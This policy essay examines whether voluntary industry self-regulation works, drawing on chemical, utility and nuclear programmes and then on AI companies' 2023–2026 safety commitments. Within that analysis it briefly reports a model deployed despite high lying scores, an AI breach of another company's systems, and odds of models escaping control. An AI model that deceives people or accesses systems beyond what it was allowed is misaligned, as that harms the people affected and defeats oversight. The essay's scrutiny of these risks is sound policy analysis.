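In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that few plants had changed status in King and Lenox's data and that the figures used to estimate output were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

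They separated the effect of membership from firms' reasons for joining by looking at each firm's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This gives Dow a reason to join Responsible Care, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so a change there can be attributed to membership. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner techniques from one plant to the other.

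Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants and run to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The increase is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Moral hazard would predict this result, but it is a stronger claim than King and Lenox's data could support, and it depends on the assumption about a firm's other plants.

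The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. Membership seems to have reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

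The programme reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and puts its name in the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A member that learns a safer procedure from another company therefore has its own reason to use it. If this is right, an AI safety body may help its members avoid failures that embarrass them but do much less to prevent harm to other people.

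Members also gained some protection from each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis and less once the industry had set up its new body. A firm could get this protection without cutting its own emissions.

### What outside certification added

King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry later changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and created a system for disciplining and helping firms that didn't comply. Certification covered headquarters and individual plants, and members' performance data went online, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine.

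Certification became mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

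King thought the reforms had helped, but the research he cited on members' environmental management appeared in 2005, too early to measure the effect of mandatory certification.

The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certify a company's management system, which the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* defines as "a set of policies and procedures". A plant can have the right procedures and still release as much pollution as before. Similarly, an auditor under the White House Accord could confirm that an AI company has internal controls without finding out whether they would stop a dangerous model.

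### Early joiners and late joiners

In the 1990s, American electric utilities worried that the Clinton administration would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. They and the Department of Energy set up a voluntary programme called the Climate Challenge. The department said that a successful effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility wrote its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. A utility could miss its target or leave the programme without penalty.

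In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 large utilities that produced 61% of US electricity. They classed utilities that signed at the official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners and those that signed later as late joiners. They estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, then tested whether these probabilities explained how much carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of electricity.

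Early joiners reduced their emissions more than utilities outside the programme. Late joiners did not, and their cooperation was only symbolic, so members as a whole did no better than non-members.

Early joiners faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators and were more visible. Late joiners had invested much less in pollution controls. They also had a new reason to sign, because staying out had started to look bad. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996 the department was announcing that members had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that a utility joining after that could assume the programme would succeed without its help.

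It is less clear that the programme caused the early joiners' cuts. These utilities had already begun to invest in cleaner plants, and the government had hinted that recorded reductions might earn credits under a future law. Delmas and Montes-Sancho try to allow for such differences, but some of the utilities might have made the same cuts without signing.

WasteWise, an EPA programme to reduce ordinary solid waste, required even less of its members. Joining was free, and members chose their own goals. They were supposed to report their results each year, but they could advertise their membership whether or not they did. According to *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005), only about 20% of members reported in 1999.

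Delmas and Keller surveyed all 947 members to find out who reported, and 106 replied. Organisations were more likely to report if they had joined to improve relations with the EPA and learn about reducing waste, and less likely if they had joined because the programme was free. Wanting to impress employees and the local community made no significant difference. This makes sense because the EPA could see who had reported, while local people would have struggled to find out. Members reported more often when their chief executive supported the programme, and less often if they already belonged to other waste programmes. Delmas and Keller think members of those other programmes may have learned that nobody enforces such rules.

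They also found that later entrants reported less, but this evidence is weak. Only members that joined in 1999 differed significantly from those that joined in the first year, and some of them may not yet have had a report due when the survey went out that December. Members that reported were also heavily overrepresented, making up about 60% of the replies. The survey doesn't show how much waste members cut, since a member could reduce its waste without reporting or report very little progress.

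### Pledges that people could easily keep

Members of these programmes largely chose their own targets and faced little or no punishment for missing them. A laboratory experiment can add punishment and keep everything else the same. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 371 participants from the National University of Singapore.

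The participants played in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points per unit, unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. If the group produced *Q* units in total, each player's risk of disaster was (*Q*/100)², capped at 100%. Players who care only about their own earnings should produce 25.8 units each, which makes the risk 60%. If they all produced 19.2 units, the risk would be 33% and each would earn about 154 points on average instead of 124.

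After three rounds, some groups could make an agreement. Each player proposed a limit on their own production, the group voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to join. In some groups, members paid a penalty of 8 points for every unit above their limit. In others, players rated each other, and the one with the best reputation at the end had a tree planted in their name.

| Rules | Average production | Joined | Members who pledged less than they had been producing | Members who kept their pledge |
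|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, ratings and penalties | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

No version of the game reduced production. Most players joined and nearly all members kept their pledges, but the pledges required little. With pledges alone, the average limit was 25.4 units, more than players produced. Penalties made members more likely to comply, but a player could avoid them by choosing a high limit or not joining. Downs and colleagues described the same pattern in treaties.

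The students played for small sums, and groups of three identical players are very different from an industry. The rules for choosing a target are closer to real life. An AI company that writes its own safety framework has even more freedom than these players, because its competitors don't vote on it. A fine for breaking the framework would therefore give the company a reason to write a weaker framework.

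### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works differently. American utilities founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The industry helped write INPO's standards, but a member cannot pick an easy target for itself. INPO monitors operating data and sends teams to plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

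INPO grades its members, and a poor grade has consequences. Its former chief executive, James Ellis, listed pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO keeps its reports confidential but can raise a problem with a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

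The regulator, the NRC, makes these threats stronger. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, for calling the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. In one case, the NRC carried out its own inspection and then ordered a shutdown.

Nuclear companies also share the financial cost of an accident. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that a federal liability law called Price-Anderson made American plants in effect insure each other. If he is also right that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, membership is effectively mandatory.

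INPO's record looks good, but nobody can measure how much of it INPO caused. Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the government regulated the same plants throughout. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because programmes that nearly every firm joins at once are hard to evaluate.

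INPO's members may also have had less reason to free-ride. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 suggested that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore pays for itself, unlike delaying the release of an AI model.

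New reactor companies are less convinced that joining is worthwhile. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Oklo, hopes to join soon, while Aalo Atomics says it is too early to commit. INPO says it is already working or talking with most of the leading new companies. Many of these companies have never run a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that established utilities have.

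The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and its head defends this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If fear of the regulator helped to create that culture, fewer inspections could weaken it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential report recommended a similar body for oil and gas companies, but as a supplement to stronger regulation, according to *Nuclear power a leader in safety* (World Nuclear News, 2011).

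### How far do these cases apply to AI?

| | Firms taking part | Can outsiders measure the harm? | Does one accident hurt all? | Who can punish a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | 130–160 | Yes, from public emissions reports | Yes, through reputation | The trade association, which never expelled anyone for breaking the codes |
| Climate Challenge | 124 agreements | Yes, from emissions data | No single accident to fear | Nobody |
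| WasteWise | 947 in 1999 | Only if members report | No | Nobody |
| INPO | Every US nuclear utility | Partly, through inspections | Yes, through reputation and insurance | INPO, insurers and the regulator |
| White House Accord on AI | 6 | Poorly | Probably, but not equally | No announced enforcement |

AI has few leading developers, so it looks more like nuclear power than like WasteWise. With six signatories, each company can watch the others, and a failure by one is hard to overlook. But King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. A utility therefore had little to lose by helping another run its plant safely, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. New AI companies may also enter the industry and see no reason to join, as some reactor start-ups have done in nuclear power.

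The effect of a voluntary programme is harder to measure in AI than in any of the environmental cases. Chemical plants reported their releases in pounds, and researchers could weight each pound by its toxicity. AI companies have no agreed unit for the risk a model adds, and no public record covers signatories and non-signatories in the same way. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They had some of the best data available, and their study still came about ten years after Responsible Care began. AI companies may have replaced their models many times before outsiders can judge whether a commitment changed the companies' behaviour.

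A catastrophe caused by AI could turn governments against all developers, just as the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan contributed to Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face brought both OpenAI and its competitors to the White House. After a smaller failure, however, customers can switch to another company's model, so a competitor might gain. The chemical industry also shows that a shared reputation is not enough to change behaviour. Its companies had suffered together after Bhopal, but members of its voluntary programme still did not cut pollution faster than non-members.

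Most AI commitments so far resemble the Climate Challenge in that a company largely sets its own target, reports on itself and can change its mind without a penalty. If they lead to the same pattern, the first companies to sign should do more than later ones. Wang and colleagues did give higher scores to early signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, but those companies, like the utilities, may have been planning to do the work anyway.

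## Have AI companies kept the safety commitments they signed?

The White House set out the eight 2023 commitments in three pages, with phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams", and gave no test for any of them. Anyone judging whether a company kept them must therefore first decide what they required. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published their own test and applied it to all 16 signatories (15 companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024).

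### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave a company one point or none for each. A company earned the point for trust and safety teams, for example, if its documents named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements. The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

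| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
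| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. All six had also signed in the first round, so it is hard to tell whether Forum membership or signing early matters more. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored no better than the lowest-scoring company in the September group. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because one indicator was belonging to a body that shares information about risks. But one point is worth only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap between the two groups.

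Companies did well on promises that suited them anyway. All 16 described what their models can do, which is also how they sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Eleven companies got nothing for protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it without the owner's controls. The average for this commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

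The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them. Half of the companies built no models that produce either, so they got these points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

### What the scores leave out

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero for it. It might have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Suppose two companies each keep 24 of the 30 promises, but one publishes evidence for all 24 and the other for only 12. They would score 80% and 40% despite behaving equally well, a slightly wider gap than the one between Forum members and the other companies.

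The scores can also overstate a company's compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

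It is even harder to tell from the scores whether signing changed anything, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with and no scores for companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices simply fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report on each commitment, for instance six months after signing, and say whether they did anything they would not have done without signing.

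The July 2023 commitments are also unclear about which models they cover. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they soon covered almost every important new model. If it means the day of each release, they bind only whichever company is ahead. The September text avoids this problem by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one.

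### Seoul: publishing a framework and following it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because their central promise was to publish a safety framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted thirteen organisations that had done so by October 2025. The thirteen included ten of the sixteen companies on the British government's original list of Seoul signatories.

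Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks by the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first ones in February 2025, the month they were due. xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it was largely placeholders. xAI published the full version in August, six months late.

The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) were missing from GovAI's count. Some may not build models powerful enough for the promise to matter much. This excuse is weaker for Z.ai and Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) included among nine leading developers. In July 2026 the index reported that Z.ai still had not published a framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish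 a full one.

The companies also promised to follow their frameworks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies for changes and possible violations. She describes three releases in which a company appeared to depart from its own rules.

xAI's framework said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is arguably a bigger danger with a coding agent, which acts on its own, than with a chatbot. On the rule as she describes it, this was a breach. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just under the limit.

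The case against OpenAI depends on the meaning of one sentence. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability, so if its reading is correct, it is unclear what would trigger the safeguards.

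Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model. If Google did the additional evaluations before the update, it kept its promise to evaluate the model, though users could not have known that at the time.

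No independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain.

### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade the nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades.

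| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for its safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, so it is not a neutral party. Several of the graders share its concerns. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. A grader with different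 views about the danger might well have given Cs instead of some of the Fs.

The order of the companies depends less on how strict the graders were. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places both here and in Wang and colleagues' study, though Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rankings depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute concedes it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also gives credit for signing the European Union's code of practice for AI, so a company can raise its grade slightly through symbolic membership.

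The graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. The graders called this a "moving goalpost". They also found that the frameworks often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, they couldn't tell which body could stop a release without its executives' consent.

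### Clauses that depend on a rival

Companies often assess a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a world without AI or the models of a few years ago. Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose frameworks used, or seemed to use, competitors' models as the baseline. These are the six Forum members that led the 2023 scores.

| Company | Framework | What the clause provides |
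|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025, since replaced | If another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | In a similar case, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Its recommended security levels "may be adjusted", for instance if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
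| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Assessments consider what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Thresholds concern "material uplift in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI said outright that they might lower their safeguards because a rival's were weak. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have acted only after consulting the government.

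Meta's clause could excuse more than it appears to. Suppose Meta and a competitor both release models that could help build a biological weapon. The attack could still happen if either model were withheld, so read literally, the clause treats neither as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice. They compare this reasoning to an argument that owners of asbestos mines could make. If a miner worked in five mines and the dust from any two was enough to make him ill, each owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some countries would hold all the owners liable anyway.

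There is a sensible idea behind these clauses. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company may gain little safety by locking up its own version, and it loses customers by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic justified their clauses by saying that the added risk would be small. To know this, a company has to establish three things:

1. The rival's model really has the dangerous ability.
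2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Each is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still trying to work out whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and a company knows far less about a competitor's model. Outside tests can also miss safeguards, such as those a developer applies before release. Williams and colleagues suggest that mistakes are likely to favour relaxing commitments, because competition tempts a company to underrate its rivals' safeguards and overrate its own.

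When a company lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, total risk stays the same only under strict conditions. For deliberate misuse, would-be attackers must know about the rival's less-protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 60 know about the rival's model and can use it. If the company drops its safeguards to the same level, the other 40 can get help too, and the number with access rises by two-thirds.

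The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe chatbots, whoever makes them. The risk of losing control similarly grows with the number of unsafe models. If each has a 1% chance of escaping control and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and nearly 6% with six. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

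Many small increases can add up to a large one. If each decision to relax raises the total risk by 5%, ten decisions raise it by 63%, even though each company could honestly call its own contribution small. The Frontier Model Forum itself has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

### Conditional cooperation or a way out?

A promise that depends on what others do can be a good strategy, as in a stag hunt or the long races that Han and colleagues modelled. A firm can deter a rival from cutting safety by publicly warning that it will match any cuts, if the rival would then quickly lose its advantage.

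For this to work, the firm has to respond only to real defections and become careful again when the rival does. OpenAI partly meets the first requirement, because it says it would rigorously confirm the facts. It also says it would publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the change publicly, and to campaign for American regulation to reduce the overall risk. But in the passages that Williams and colleagues quote, neither company promises to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

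OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is especially useful because it allows for mistakes in judging the rival's safeguards. Suppose two firms both have safeguards at level 8 out of 10, and each underestimates the other's by 1 because it can't see all of them. If each may drop to the level it believes the other has, the first goes down to 7. The second then thinks the first is at 6 and drops to 6. This can continue to zero, although neither meant to undercut the other. If each must instead stay at least 1 above the level it believes the other has, the first firm stays at 8. But if the error is 2 and the margin is still 1, the first firm can drop to 7, and the decline begins again. OpenAI does not specify in the clause how large its margin would be.

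The bigger weakness is that many developers could trigger such a clause. Conditional cooperation works best between two firms that watch each other. In an open industry, a single careless developer can release everyone else from their promises, even if it never made any itself. The July index gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for their frameworks. Once a developer like this has a model above one of OpenAI's thresholds, OpenAI may be able to invoke its clause, however carefully Anthropic and Google behave.

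OpenAI's clause is therefore the closest of the six to conditional cooperation, but it would let the company out of its commitment if even one developer in the industry were persistently careless. The looser clauses from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon look more like ways out from the start. They include the comparison in the definition of danger, so a company could conclude that its model falls below the threshold without announcing that it had lowered its standards.

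### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strongest commitment any leading developer had made. Anthropic promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, which no longer promised to pause if the company couldn't meet its own safety standards.

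Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the ordinary free-rider problem when he told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason, which was that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding those capabilities would stop the company's work while competitors carried on, everyone involved in the testing knows which result the company needs. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy, and dropping it might make them more reliable.

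The point about incentives is fair, but it doesn't show that dropping the promise to pause was the best remedy. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The pressure would then have fallen on people who didn't depend on the model's release. But this would not have addressed Kaplan's problem, because Anthropic would still have paused alone.

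The decision was foreseeable. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing companies that fund billion-dollar training runs wouldn't accept promises that cut into their returns, so even a company founded for safety would have to behave much like any other. Gallagher largely agrees with Anthropic about the cause, writing that the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone".

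She is harsher about how Anthropic had complied with a California law a few weeks earlier. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the law but wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, and left its detailed policy voluntary. It could then drop the pause without changing anything the law obliged it to do.

The Future of Life Institute's graders wanted Anthropic to reverse the decision, and said that the retreats by Anthropic and the other leading companies had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while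 racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. Their statement is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the July index, since the best grade was only a C+. Neither shows whether the new policy made Anthropic's models more dangerous, which depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old one.

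The change looks worse because Anthropic had already benefited from its promise. From 2023 to 2026, customers, employees and officials could give it credit for a promise that would burden it only in the future. Anthropic withdrew the promise before any publicly known pause. It did so openly rather than secretly breaking the rules, but it still gained the goodwill and avoided the burden. In its defence, no rival had offered to share that burden. The heads of several leading companies have since said that they would support a slowdown if others joined, but none has committed to going first.

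### Washington and Paris in 2026

The newest pledges cover more ground than Anthropic's old policy but say less about what a company must give up.

| | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and six countries, including France and Canada |
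| Main duties | Internal controls, a team to run them, an outside assessment, a board committee | Disclosure of abilities and risks, shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, outside testing where appropriate |
| Monitoring | Auditors who report to the company's own board committee | No deadlines or common limits to check against |
| Penalties | None announced | None reported |

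The accord requires companies to monitor their models for abilities related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies must also implement controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the breach of Hugging Face. Because the duty is to implement controls, a developer whose model broke into another company's systems could argue that it had complied, since it had controls in place even though they failed.

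Policing safety commitments is itself a public good, so companies can free-ride on that too. Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other," as Scribner and colleagues reported. But a company that investigates a competitor pays for the work and antagonizes the competitor, while all the others benefit if it finds something. It also has a commercial motive to exaggerate, so outsiders would have reason to doubt its claims. And it usually can't see inside a competitor's systems.

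Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that he would soon name somebody to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts against companies for misleading the public about their own practices.

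In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed at the White House to let the government review their most advanced models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the terms, including which models they cover. Without the terms, a company's customers and competitors can't tell whether it is complying, though officials may know.

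The Paris Call asks for some measures that outsiders could check for, such as a mechanism for shutting down a model during training. But without shared limits on risk, a company could build the mechanism, decide that no danger was serious enough to use it, and still comply fully.

### Kept, broken, rewritten or too vague

The evidence supports a firm verdict on only a few of these promises.

| Promise | Verdict | Basis |
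|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House, 2023) | Kept | All 16 companies published this |
| Empower trust and safety teams (White House, 2023) | Too vague | Two companies got the point, but the text defines neither the teams nor their powers |
| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | Unknown for most | Eleven companies published too little to earn a point |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Kept by the six Forum members, late at xAI, broken by Z.ai | Publication dates and the July 2026 index |
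| Don't deploy a model that lies more than half the time (xAI) | Broken | A score of 71.9% a week after xAI published the rule |
| Follow the framework for GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think (OpenAI, Google) | Disputed | The companies and their critics read the rules or the facts differently |
| Pause if safeguards fall short (Anthropic) | Rewritten | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| White House Accord and Paris Call (2026) | Too vague, and too early | Both are less than three months old |

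The pattern only roughly fits the earlier prediction that firms will keep promises outsiders can check and neglect the rest. xAI broke a promise that anybody could check, and did so within a week. Cost seems to matter at least as much as whether outsiders can check. Publishing a description of a model costs a company far less than holding back a finished product or halting development.

A company's compliance record also doesn't show when the company has rewritten a promise. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its own policy in January 2026 and again in March might have found it fully compliant both times, even though Anthropic had removed its promise to pause by March.

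## Can rival firms slow down together without an outside enforcer?

Jared Kaplan defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause by pointing to competitors that weren't slowing down. Seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Within nine hours, the leaders of those competitors had endorsed it in separate posts, with no joint statement, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They were Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

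More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed a statement in July called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It described intense pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing the whole industry.

### What each company's restraint depended on

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training. His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it was the only step he committed Anthropic to without conditions. The second included limits on speed and required coordination with other companies and, for some measures, government support, so Anthropic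 did not promise to slow down alone. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz quotes his further condition that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

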